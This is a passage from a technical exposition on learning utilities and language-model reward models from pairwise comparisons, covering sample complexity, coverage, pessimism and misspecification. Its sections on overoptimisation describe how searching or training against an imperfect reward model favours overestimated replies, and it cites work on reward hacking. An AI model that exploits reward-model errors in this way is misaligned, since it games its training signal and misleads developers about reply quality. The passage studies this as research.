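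These two conditions are not enough. Suppose flats differ only in quiet, from 0 to 1, and the renter prefers quieter flats. After any finite number of comparisons that never involve a flat at exactly 0, the analyst can fit all the answers with a utility that starts at 1 for zero quiet and falls steeply to 0 at a quiet level just below that of the noisiest flat compared. It then rises steadily back to 1 at full quiet. As the comparisons include noisier flats, the analyst can move the low point closer to zero quiet. Every such estimate is locally strict and fits perfectly, but in the limit the flat at zero quiet ties with every other flat. Chambers and colleagues therefore require the set of candidate preferences to be closed, meaning that a sequence of candidates can't converge to something outside the set. A fixed limit on steepness excludes this example because the initial fall eventually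 becomes too steep. Monotonicity also excludes it, because utility can then never fall as quiet increases.

The comparisons must also cover the space. In a designed experiment, the analyst must choose options that come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and eventually compare every pair of the chosen options. If the options are random, every region must have a positive chance of being drawn, and exact ties must have probability zero. The answers may contain errors as long as the better option is more likely to win, which holds in the Bradley–Terry model.

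Under these conditions, the candidate preference that contradicts the fewest answers converges to the true one. This estimator is a version of Manski's maximum score rule without the assumption of linear utility. Convergence alone doesn't limit how many comparisons are needed, so Chambers and colleagues also assume that the set of candidates has a finite VC dimension, a measure of its richness explained below. The number of comparisons needed is then of order log(1/δ)/r², where r is the smallest excess error among candidates at least a given distance from the true preference.

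### From preferences to utilities

Recovering the preference doesn't automatically recover a utility function. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) constructs a sequence of utilities that all represent the same preference but converge to a constant. Each successive utility is a smaller copy of the true one with a larger constant added, so fixing the function's overall size doesn't prevent the problem. The analyst can prevent it by fixing both the level and the scale, for instance by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.

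Another solution is to define an option's utility as the number t for which the person is indifferent between that option and one that scores t on every feature. Economists call this the Wald representation. The linear renter's utilities already have this form because the weights sum to 1. For example, Flat A's utility of 0.43 means the renter is indifferent between Flat A and a flat that scores 0.43 on every feature.

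For Lipschitz utilities of this kind, with V the VC dimension, Chambers and colleagues bound the largest error in the utility of any option by a constant times

(K√(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/d),

where K is another constant. The number of comparisons that guarantees an error of ε therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ with two features and 1/ε²⁰ with ten. Halving the error multiplies it by 16 in the first case and by about a million in the second. They also cover preferences that stay the same when both options are scaled by the same factor, but the exponents then double.

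The number of comparisons needed may be lower than the bound, but for some sets of candidates it still grows quickly with d. Suppose two candidate utilities differ by ε at one flat and are identical outside a region of width about ε around it. A random comparison can distinguish them only if one flat falls in that region, with probability of order ε^d, and the other flat's utility falls between the values the two candidates give the first, with probability of order ε. So the analyst needs at least on the order of 1/ε^(d+1) comparisons, or 1/ε¹¹ with ten features. When the VC dimension is finite, few comparisons are enough to predict most answers, but the guarantee here covers the utility of every option.

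The theorem also assumes that the better option wins with at least some fixed probability above one half, however close the two options are. The Bradley–Terry model violates this assumption, so the rate doesn't directly apply to it.

### Which classes of preferences have finite VC dimension?

The VC dimension of a class of utilities is the size of the largest set of pairs for which, whatever the answers, some utility in the class fits them. With three features and non-negative weights, linear utilities can give all four combinations of answers to two well-chosen comparisons. For three comparisons they can give at most seven of the eight, as shown earlier, so their VC dimension is 2.

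Lipschitz utilities have infinite VC dimension. The analyst can pick any number of pairs in which no flat appears twice, and for every possible set of answers, some Lipschitz utility with a small peak at the preferred flat in each pair produces them. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), a class can be learned with one sample size that works for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. So if the analyst knows only that utility changes gradually, no number of comparisons guarantees the right order for most new pairs of flats. The grid avoids this problem by tolerating mistakes that lose less than ε in utility.

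Pathikrit Basu and Federico Echenique calculated VC dimensions for theories of choice under uncertainty, in which the outcome of an option depends on which of several states of the world occurs. Chambers and colleagues report that they found a finite value for three of them:

- Expected utility, in which a person weights the utility in each state by its probability.
- Choquet expected utility, in which a person attaches a weight to every set of states, and the weights need not add up as probabilities do.
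- Max-min preferences with two states, in which a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them.

### Power means

Max-min preferences can be much harder to learn when there are more than two states. With two states, two numbers describe the range of probabilities. With three, the set of probabilities can be any convex shape within a triangle, with any number of corners. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) notes that max-min preferences have infinite VC dimension in Basu and Echenique's setting. The paper studies a different class, in which judging by the minimum is easy to learn.

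In their setting, a policy maker compares policies that affect d people. The analyst knows how much utility uᵢ each person gets from each policy but not how the policy maker combines these utilities. The candidates are the weighted power means,

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ)^(1/p),

with non-negative weights that sum to 1. At p = 1 this is the weighted average. As p approaches 0, it becomes a weighted product, and as p goes to −∞ it becomes the smallest utility. The same formula can describe one person's utility over features, including that of the renter who judges a flat by its worse feature.

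For example, suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives both of them 0.4. With equal weights, the first policy has the higher mean if p is above 1/2, and the second does if p is below 1/2. Comparing these policies therefore splits the possible values of p at 1/2. With more people, the preferred policy can switch several times as p increases, but no more than about 2d times, so n comparisons split the values of p into at most about 2dn + 1 intervals. All 2ⁿ possible records can occur only if there are at least that many intervals, so n can't be much larger than log₂ d.

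Pardeshi and colleagues show that the VC dimension is less than 2(log₂ d + 1) if the analyst knows the weights, and less than 8(d log₂ d + 1) otherwise. For ten people (d = 10), these limits are 8.6 and 274. They also give lower bounds of log₂ d + 1 and d − 1, but their lemma appears to swap them. As printed, it requires the VC dimension for ten people with known weights to be at least 9 and less than 8.6.

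For a fixed accuracy, prediction therefore requires on the order of log d or d log d comparisons. If each answer is wrong with the same probability ρ, the bound rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Pardeshi and colleagues also cover logistic errors that depend on the difference in log M, but for these they bound the error in predicting choice probabilities.

The model is hard to fit because the fitting problem can have several local optima. Pardeshi and colleagues therefore try many values of p and search for the best weights at each. They tested this method on simulated decisions at p = −1.62, using utilities that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved with a food-donation charity. The estimated weights approached the true ones as the number of comparisons grew, but the estimates of p varied considerably. They suggest that changing p affects the fit less when p is negative,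 so predictions can then be accurate even if the estimate of p is not.

### Ideal points with an unknown distance

In the ideal-point model described earlier, the analyst knew how to measure the distance between an option and the person's ideal. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) suppose the analyst must learn this too. The squared distance between an option x and a person's ideal point r is (x − r)ᵀM(x − r), where M is an unknown symmetric matrix whose entries determine how much each feature, and each pair of features, counts.

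M and r multiply each other in this formula, which would make fitting difficult. Canal and colleagues avoid this by estimating v = −2Mr in place of r. The difference between the squared distances to items x and y is then

xᵀMx − yᵀMy + (x − y)·v,

which is linear in M and v. As with a known distance, the model is a linear utility, but its features now include every product of two coordinates. The price is the number of weights. With ten coordinates, M has 55 distinct entries and v has 10, so learning one person's preferences means estimating 65 numbers.

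If everyone shares the same M, K people together have 55 + 10K unknowns. Canal and colleagues prove that if each measurement gives the exact difference in squared distance, this many measurements can be enough and fewer never are. With 100 people, this is fewer than 11 per person. For ordinary answers with errors, their bound on the excess prediction loss is of order √((d² + Kd)/n), apart from logarithms, where n is the total number of answers. About d + d²/K comparisons per person are therefore enough for a fixed accuracy, so learning M adds relatively few comparisons per person when there are many more people than coordinates.

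They also bound the error in M and v for a known error distribution, but this bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Maximum likelihood for linear utilities achieves n^(−1/2), so the slower rate probably comes from the method of proof.

Their test with real people used 48 respondents' choices among 37 colours, each described by its lightness and two hues. Assuming that all three coordinates count equally gave clearly worse predictions than learning a shared M. Learning a separate M for each person did slightly worse than sharing one when each person had answered fewer than 20 questions, but better once they had answered many more. We would expect this if people measure distance in similar but not identical ways. Learning a separate M involves nine unknowns per person, compared with just over three when M is shared.

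### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A kernel lets the analyst use a very long or even infinite list of features without writing it down. The kernel k(x, x′) is the product φ(x)·φ(x′) of two options' feature lists, and a common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the distance over which utilities remain similar. The best-fitting utility, with a penalty on the length of the weight vector, is always a weighted sum of kernels centred on the options that people compared. The analyst therefore has at most 2n coefficients to find, even if φ is infinitely long.

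The standard bound doesn't depend on the number of features either. If k(x, x) is at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most B, the expected logistic loss of the utility fitted to n comparisons exceeds the best possible by at most order B/√n. On the order of B²/ε² comparisons are therefore enough to bring the excess loss down to ε.

But B can be very large for a utility that is only Lipschitz. With a smooth kernel, each separate peak or dip of a given steepness adds at least a fixed amount to B². A utility like the one in the grid argument has (1/ε)^d peaks and dips, so the bound grows at least as fast as 1/ε^(d+2). Kernels help when the true utility is smooth enough to have a short weight vector.

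A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method that uses the same kernel. The analyst treats the utilities of all options as jointly normal, with k(x, x′) as the covariance between the utilities of x and x′, and updates this distribution after each answer. The result includes a measure of uncertainty, even for options that nobody compared. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani applied this method to pairwise comparisons in 2005. With ℓ = 0.3 and two uniformly distributed features, the correlation between the utilities of two flats at a typical distance from each other is 0.16. With ten features it is 0.0001, so an answer about one flat provides almost no information about another.

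### Neural networks

Developers of reward models usually score a reply by passing its embedding, a numerical description of the reply, through a neural network. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each reply in a typical data set for a reward model appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for it. By contrast, in Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of competing systems, 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons.

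Sun and colleagues assume a Bradley–Terry model and an unknown reward that is a smooth function of a known embedding with d dimensions. Smoothness is measured by β, which is 1 for a Lipschitz function and larger for functions with more derivatives. Apart from logarithms, they show that the error in the predicted choice probabilities, measured by a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most of order

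n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)),

where α is larger when near-certain answers are rarer. The result requires a network of suitable size whose fit is close to the best possible, which training doesn't guarantee.

Luo and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated reward by a term of order n^(−β/(d+2β)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. If we treat both results as bounds on a squared error ε², the number of comparisons needed grows as follows.

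| Smoothness β | Dimensions d | Luo and colleagues | Sun and colleagues, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε⁴ |
| 1 | 10 | 1/ε²⁴ | 1/ε¹² |
| 10 | 2 | 1/ε^4.4 | 1/ε^2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε³ |

Luo and colleagues' exponents are twice as large because their proof allows for the same random variation in the log-likelihood for every network, although the variation matters less for networks close to the truth. At α = 1, the other bound matches the 1/ε^(d+2) of the grid with errors. Neither result gives networks an advantage over a grid if the utility is merely Lipschitz.

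Luo and colleagues' setting is also only partly continuous. Their reward varies smoothly with the prompt, but the possible replies form a fixed list, and the coverage condition requires the comparison graph over that list to be well connected. The theorem therefore extends to new prompts but not to new replies.

The theory is a poor guide to network size. For 16,384 comparisons, ten dimensions and β = 1, Luo and colleagues' formulas give a network about 45,600 units wide and 43,000 layers deep. Their simulations with the same number of comparisons and dimensions used networks of 3 to 13 layers. As the networks grew, the loss fell and then rose, but a wide range of sizes did nearly as well as the best.

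Real embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, and both bounds are then useless unless the reward is extraordinarily smooth. Networks still predict preferences well, which suggests that real rewards have more structure than the theorems assume. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber showed in 2020 that deep networks can exploit one such structure in ordinary regression. If the unknown function is built up in steps that each combine only a few variables, the rate depends on the number of variables in each step rather than the full dimension.

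### When the features are learned too

The linear bounds apply to a reward model with a linear last layer only if developers fix its features φ before seeing the comparisons. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume this and don't address how to learn φ. If developers also train φ on the comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the candidates include every utility that the whole network can represent. The VC dimension of common networks grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, so with billions of parameters and far fewer comparisons, a bound based on VC dimension guarantees nothing.

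The number of comparisons needed in practice is probably much smaller, because training starts from features that the model learned by predicting text and may change them only slightly. None of the theorems described here quantifies this reduction.

Canal and colleagues give a result with a separate term for learning features. Suppose that only r unknown combinations of the d recorded features affect anyone's preferences, so that M has rank r. The total number of comparisons needed for a fixed accuracy with K people is then of order dr + Kr, where the first term is for finding the combinations and the second is for learning each person's tastes. With d = 1,000 and r = 5, one person alone would need on the order of 5,000 comparisons, but 1,000 people would need about 10 each. The proof requires far more people, on the order of d², though Canal and colleagues believe that d is enough.

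Freezing the features avoids having to learn them, but it can leave an error that more data won't remove. For the renter who judges a flat by the worse of its scores for floor space and quiet, a linear last layer will always misorder one pair in six if pre-training supplies only those two scores as features. If pre-training also supplies the smaller of the two scores, the last layer can order every pair correctly by giving all its weight to that feature.

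## Does a learned utility hold for options unlike those compared?

A guarantee of low prediction error applies to new pairs drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones. But analysts often use a learned utility to search for the best option, which may be unlike anything people compared. The best flat in a city, for example, may differ from every flat the renter has judged. Similarly, a language model trained to earn a high estimated reward writes replies that its earlier version seldom wrote. The search result then depends on how accurate the estimate is for these unfamiliar options, and the recorded pairs may provide little evidence of that.

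### A direction that the pairs did not test

Take again the site where all the flats stand in one street, equally close to work. However many error-free answers the analyst collects, they fit all weights of the form

(0.625(1 − t), 0.375(1 − t), t)

with t at least 0 and below 1. The renter's own weights have t = 0.2. Now the analyst has to recommend one of two flats elsewhere in the city.

| | Floor space | Quiet | Closeness to work | True utility | Utility for a given t |
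|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.5 − 0.4t |
| Flat F | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.4 + 0.5t |

Flat F is better than flat E if t is above 1/9. An estimate with t = 0.05 orders every pair in the street correctly but ranks flat E above flat F, so a renter who follows it loses 0.08 in utility. Another million comparisons from the same street would not correct this error.

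The problem is milder when the compared pairs differ only slightly in some direction. Suppose flats on the site differ a tenth as much in closeness as in the other two features, answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with s = 1, and no rule fixes the sum of the weights. After 24,000 comparisons of random flats, the typical error in the utility difference is 0.02 for a pair like those compared, but the standard error is 0.25 for flats E and F, which differ mainly in closeness.

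### Searching favours overestimated options

An option can have the highest estimated utility because it is good or because the analyst has overestimated it, and a wider search finds more overestimated options. Suppose a reward model scores 99 per cent of a language model's replies exactly right, and the utilities of these replies follow a standard normal distribution. The other 1 per cent are odd replies with a true utility of −1, which the reward model scores as 5. This reward model misorders fewer than 2 per cent of random pairs of replies. The next table shows the average results when the language model writes N replies and returns the one with the highest estimated reward.

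| Replies N | Estimated reward of the chosen reply | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 3.60 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 4.83 | −0.71 |

The estimated reward keeps rising, but the true reward rises at first and then falls below that of a single random reply. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and whether it happens depends on how the errors are distributed. If the replies had independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance, choosing a reply with a higher estimated reward would always raise the expected true reward, though by less than the increase in the estimate. In the table, the true reward falls because a few replies have very large errors.

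Searching over fewer replies also limits how large the reward model's error can get. When the highest-scoring of N replies is chosen, any particular reply is at most N times as likely to be chosen as it is to appear in a single draw, whatever the scoring rule. The reward model's mean squared error on chosen replies is therefore at most N times its mean squared error on single draws. The root-mean-square error can grow by at most a factor of 4 for N = 16 and a factor of 100 for N = 10,000.

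A reward model's accuracy on test pairs is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will perform in a search. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) lists several earlier evaluations that measured accuracy and search performance separately.

### One unlucky answer among many

Zhu and colleagues show in Theorem 3.9 that having many comparisons does not by itself prevent this kind of failure. Their example has four options, true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9) and s = 1.

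| Option | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between options 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining one is between options 2 and 3, which differ only in the first. Option 3 has the higher utility by 1, but option 2 still wins with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27 per cent. If it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, which makes option 2 look better than option 3. It also makes option 1 look better than option 4, because those two differ only in the first feature as well. The analyst therefore picks option 1 or 2, whose utility is at least 1 lower than that of option 4.

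The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the average loss for every n above 1. The printed proof covers only n above 500, but the bound also holds for smaller samples and can be raised to 0.26. After the unlucky answer, the estimated first weight is positive unless option 1 wins far more of its comparisons than expected, and the chance of that is at most about 2 per cent.

Options 2 and 3 are compared only once, however large n grows, so the distribution of pairs changes with n. The theorem shows that no bound on the loss can depend on n alone, because a million comparisons may include only one that matters for the decision. It does not show that maximum likelihood fails forever on a fixed distribution. If that pair made up a fixed 1 per cent of the data, 100,000 comparisons would include about 1,000 of that pair, and the failure would practically never occur.

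### Choosing by the lowest plausible reward

Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic alternative. The analyst first computes the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ and then considers all weights near it. Lemma 3.1 gives the radius r of a region that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, where the difference covariance Σ determines how far the region extends in each direction. Each option gets the lowest reward that any weights in the region would give it, and the analyst picks the option for which this lowest reward is highest. The score of option x is

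ŵ·(φ(x) − v) − r·c(x), where c(x) = ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ(x) − v)‖.

The first term is the estimated reward relative to a reference option with features v. The second is a penalty. The coverage term c(x) is large if x differs from the reference in directions that the compared pairs hardly tested. The small number λ keeps c(x) finite if the pairs did not test a direction at all.

The reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences. Zhu and colleagues give an example with only two options, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both have the same value for the first feature, so no comparison tests it, and without a reference both would get huge penalties for it. If one option is the reference, the coverage term of the other is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

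Theorem 3.2 bounds the loss. If the region contains the true weights, no option's score exceeds its true reward relative to the reference. The chosen option is therefore worth at least its score, which is at least the score of the truly best option x*. That score is at most 2r·c(x*) below the true reward of x*, so

loss ≤ 2r·c(x*).

Some methods need the comparisons to cover only the best option well. An analyst who simply maximises the estimated reward also needs accurate estimates for the bad options, since an error could make any of them look best.

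In the four-option problem with n = 1,000 and option 3 as the reference, the coverage terms are 0 for option 3, about 1 for option 4 and about 32 for options 1 and 2. (The proof gives n/(n − 1) for option 4 and the formula yields its square root, but both are close to 1.) Option 3 has a score of exactly 0. If the region contains the true weights, the scores of options 1 and 2 can't exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, so the pessimist never picks either. At worst, the penalty on option 4 outweighs its small advantage and the pessimist picks option 3, losing 0.1 in reward. The penalty shrinks as 1/√n, so with enough data the pessimist picks option 4.

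For a language model, the analyst chooses a reply to every prompt, and the coverage term uses the average features of the best replies. Theorem 3.10 shows that pessimism is close to optimal here. If the coverage term is at most Λ and n is large enough, no method can guarantee an average loss below a constant times Λ√(m/n).

Pessimism has the weakness of favouring options like those people have already compared. In the one-street example, it penalises every flat outside the street, whether closer to work or further away, so it will usually recommend a flat in the street even if the renter would prefer flat F. Only new comparisons can reveal that preference. If the analyst can ask more questions, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two options whose difference the data covers least.

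They also note that the method may not be directly usable if the reward is a neural network. InstructGPT's developers achieved a similar effect by penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, and the theorem provides a rationale for this penalty. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), another common approach is to train several reward models and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree.

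### Connectivity

The coverage term concerns one option. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well one set of pairs prepares the analyst for another set as a whole. For a utility function f, write Δf for the utility difference that f gives a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all pairs of candidate functions f and g, of

average of (Δf − Δg)² over the compared pairs / average of (Δf − Δg)² over the new pairs.

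Connectivity is 1 if compared and new pairs come from the same distribution, and 0 if two candidate utilities agree on every compared pair but disagree on some new ones. Taking f as the estimated utility and g as the true one shows that the mean squared error on new pairs is at most the error on compared pairs divided by the connectivity.

In the tabular setting, Pukdee and colleagues show that connectivity is λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian L, times a factor that depends only on the length of the list. For the four wines from earlier, if the new pairs are random pairs of different wines, connectivity is 0 for the disconnected graph, 0.29 for the chain, 0.5 for the star and 1 if people compared all six pairs equally often.

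For linear utilities, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_new^(−1/2) Σ Σ_new^(−1/2),

where Σ_new is the difference covariance of the new pairs. If new pairs vary equally in all directions, this is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ divided by that common variance. Unlike the smallest eigenvalue of Σ itself, it doesn't change when the analyst measures a feature in different units. On the site where closeness varied a tenth as much as the other features, connectivity to pairs in which all three vary equally is 0.01, so the root-mean-square error can be up to ten times as large on the new pairs.

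Pukdee and colleagues use the margin, the size of the true utility difference between two options, to get from this error to accuracy. The estimate orders a pair correctly if its error in the utility difference is smaller than the margin. The share of pairs with an error of at least k is at most the mean squared error divided by k². Suppose the mean squared error is 0.0001 on the compared pairs and connectivity is 0.01. The mean squared error on new pairs is then at most 0.01, so at most 0.01/0.5² = 4 per cent of new pairs have an error of at least 0.5. If 90 per cent of new pairs have margins of at least 0.5, the estimate orders at least 90 − 4 = 86 per cent of new pairs correctly.

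Connectivity describes the worst case because it is a minimum over all pairs of candidates. In simulations with 16 items and a small neural network, Pukdee and colleagues varied how often the rejected option was a good one. Connectivity fell when this happened very rarely or very often. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing pairs to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were large, because with small margins even a well-connected sample left errors large enough to reverse the order of many pairs.

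### A test on four preference data sets

Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets, using fixed features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a data set about following general instructions, with labels from a separate reward model. The table gives averages over five runs.

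| Training data | Average learned margin | Reported connectivity | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

With the same number of comparisons, training on data from another source lowered accuracy by between 4 and 8 percentage points. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, and the models trained on them did worst on general instructions. Models trained on SHP did better even though SHP had the smallest margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. They attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger margins.

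Four data sets are too few to establish this explanation. The judges may also have valued different things in different data sets, which would lower accuracy even with perfect coverage. HH-RLHF has larger margins and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF, but its accuracy is 0.8 percentage points lower. This gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

The connectivity values are also hard to interpret. By definition, the connectivity of UltraFeedback to its own test pairs should be about 1, but the reported value is 0.0009. Each reported value may be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ without the adjustment for the test pairs. If so, it would measure how evenly each data set varies across directions, but not how well it covers UltraFeedback.

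### Pairing the best of N replies

Developers often build preference data by generating N replies to a prompt, asking a judge for the best, and pairing it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs. The cleanest case is one in which the rejected reply is a separate random draw. Let F(y) be the share of replies no better than y. If no single reply has a noticeable probability, the best of N has a density N·F(y)^(N−1) times that of a random reply, and the learned reward is

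(N − 1)·ln F(y) + a constant.

This ranks all replies correctly, but it depends on true utility only through that ranking. The difference in learned reward between two replies therefore reflects how many replies lie between them, not how much better one is. If the rejected reply comes from the same N candidates, as it usually does in practice, the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits exactly, but the learned reward approaches a similar target as N grows.

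The choice of N has two opposing effects.

| N | Learned difference between the 90th and the 50th percentile | Share of pairs in which both replies are below the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.1% |
| 16 | 8.8 | 0.0008% |

Larger margins allow for larger errors. But the best of 16 replies is almost never mediocre, so the data hardly ever compares two mediocre replies directly. The comparison graph approaches a star centred on the best reply, or a single line if the judge pairs the best with the worst. Pukdee and colleagues show that connectivity can shrink exponentially with the number of replies, N, whereas margins grow only linearly. For the star, however, their upper bound on connectivity includes a term that does not shrink with N, because every reply is still compared with the best one.

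Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a large N helps when n is small, but a small N is better when n is large. In simulations with rejected replies drawn separately, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values with 8,192 or more pairs, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, however, a small N never overtook a large one, and 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. They suggest that connectivity mattered less there because the test pairs did not cover all kinds of reply evenly.

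Their advice to use a large N when labels are scarce saves effort only if the judge can pick the best of N replies quickly, without comparing them two at a time. They state that a judge can find the best reply with at most log₂ N pairwise comparisons in a knockout tournament, but log₂ N is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. With pairwise comparisons, the 2,048 pairs with N = 16 therefore require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with N = 2 require.

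Developers can also change which replies they generate. The reward model learns a larger difference between two replies when more of the generated replies fall between them in quality. For safety, where the model has to separate harmful from acceptable replies, generating more replies near the 15th percentile of quality improved accuracy, while generating more near the 85th substantially reduced it.

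### How far can a search go with a given number of comparisons?

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured overoptimisation by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its judgements and optimised language models against these. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold reward first rose in proportion to √K and then fell, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's replies have moved from the original distribution. Picking the best of N replies gives a K of ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for N = 16.

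*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger reward models gave higher gold scores in that study. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slowed overoptimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each further round helped less. The 2022 study also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect.

Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the rewards of all possible replies are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and each reply suits a given prompt with probability p. After M comparisons, the average gain in true reward over the original model is at most

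σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K in this formula limits how strongly any method can favour good replies without moving further from the original model. The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The analyst knows nothing about any other reply, so the gain can't exceed the expected advantage of the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues describe a set of comparisons for which the gain grows with K and M at the same rate, up to a constant factor, even when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

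The ceiling rises very slowly with the amount of data. It is 3.9σ when pM is 1,000 and 5.4σ when pM is a million. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in proportion to ln(pM). A smaller K misses possible gains, while a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Assuming independent rewards is a strong assumption, because a comparison then gives no information about replies outside it, as in the tabular setting but with a very long list. If reward is linear in known features, comparisons of some replies also help to rank replies that nobody has seen. With well-covered features and K fixed, more data then makes the estimate accurate, and the gain levels off at its value for the true weights.

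Even so, the law fitted well in experiments with real reward models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. Growth proportional to √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gain and fitted significantly better than growth proportional to M or √M. This comparison is a weak test, because both alternatives predict gains that grow faster than either theory allows. A curve that levels off, as linear utility implies, would be harder to tell apart from √(ln M) over a limited range of M.

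## What is estimated when people disagree or the choice model is wrong?

Most guarantees for answers with errors assume that one true utility function produced every answer and that the analyst knows how errors depend on the margin. But data sets often pool answers from many people, and even one person may not follow a random utility model. Maximum likelihood still returns weights in these cases, and with enough comparisons they stop changing, so the estimate looks as precise as it would under the right model.

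### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues worked out what the estimate settles on. For a given pair, let p be the true share of answers that favour the second option and q the share that a Bradley–Terry model predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

is zero if q = p and grows as q moves away from p. Their Theorem 5.2 shows that with unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the utility function with the smallest average divergence, where each pair counts in proportion to how often people compared it. If some utility function matches every p, the fit finds it. If none does, the fit finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, and some of its predictions stay wrong.

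This was tested on 16 simulated items with two sets of answer probabilities. The first set followed a Bradley–Terry model. The second was altered so that no utility function could match it, but the closest Bradley–Terry model stayed the same. The table gives the average error in the predicted probabilities.

| Comparisons | Bradley–Terry model true | Bradley–Terry model false |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
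| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

In both cases the learned utilities approached the same target, and at 131,072 comparisons they were slightly closer to it when the model was false. The error of 0.066 therefore comes largely from the model. It still fell by 8 per cent over the last fourfold increase in data, so the simulation doesn't show where it would level off.

Because the fit weights pairs by frequency, a different choice of pairs can lead to a different utility function. Suppose 40 per cent of tasters rank three wines A, B, C, 30 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 30 per cent rank them C, A, B, and nobody makes errors. A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. No scores can reproduce these three majorities, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must also score above C. The next table shows the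 Bradley–Terry scores fitted to unlimited data, with C's score set to 0.

| Comparisons of A with C for each comparison of A with B or B with C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.18 | −0.09 | 0 |

Comparing A with C more often reverses the whole ranking. Under a correct model, it would only have made some scores more precise.

Using the wrong formula for one person's utility has the same effect. An example is the renter who judges each flat by the lower of its scores for floor space and quiet. On a site where every flat scores lower for quiet than for floor space, this renter's choices depend only on quiet, and a linear fit gives floor space a weight of 0 and quiet a weight of 1. On a site where every flat scores lower for floor space, the fit gives the reverse. Each fit predicts the renter's choices on its own site perfectly, so more comparisons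 from that site would make the analyst more confident without revealing the error.

Developers can sometimes make the Bradley–Terry model true by design. Suppose they draw the preferred reply from one source and the rejected reply, independently, from another. If the sources produce reply y with probabilities p₊(y) and p₋(y), the odds that y rather than y′ is the preferred one of the two are

p₊(y)p₋(y′)/(p₊(y′)p₋(y)),

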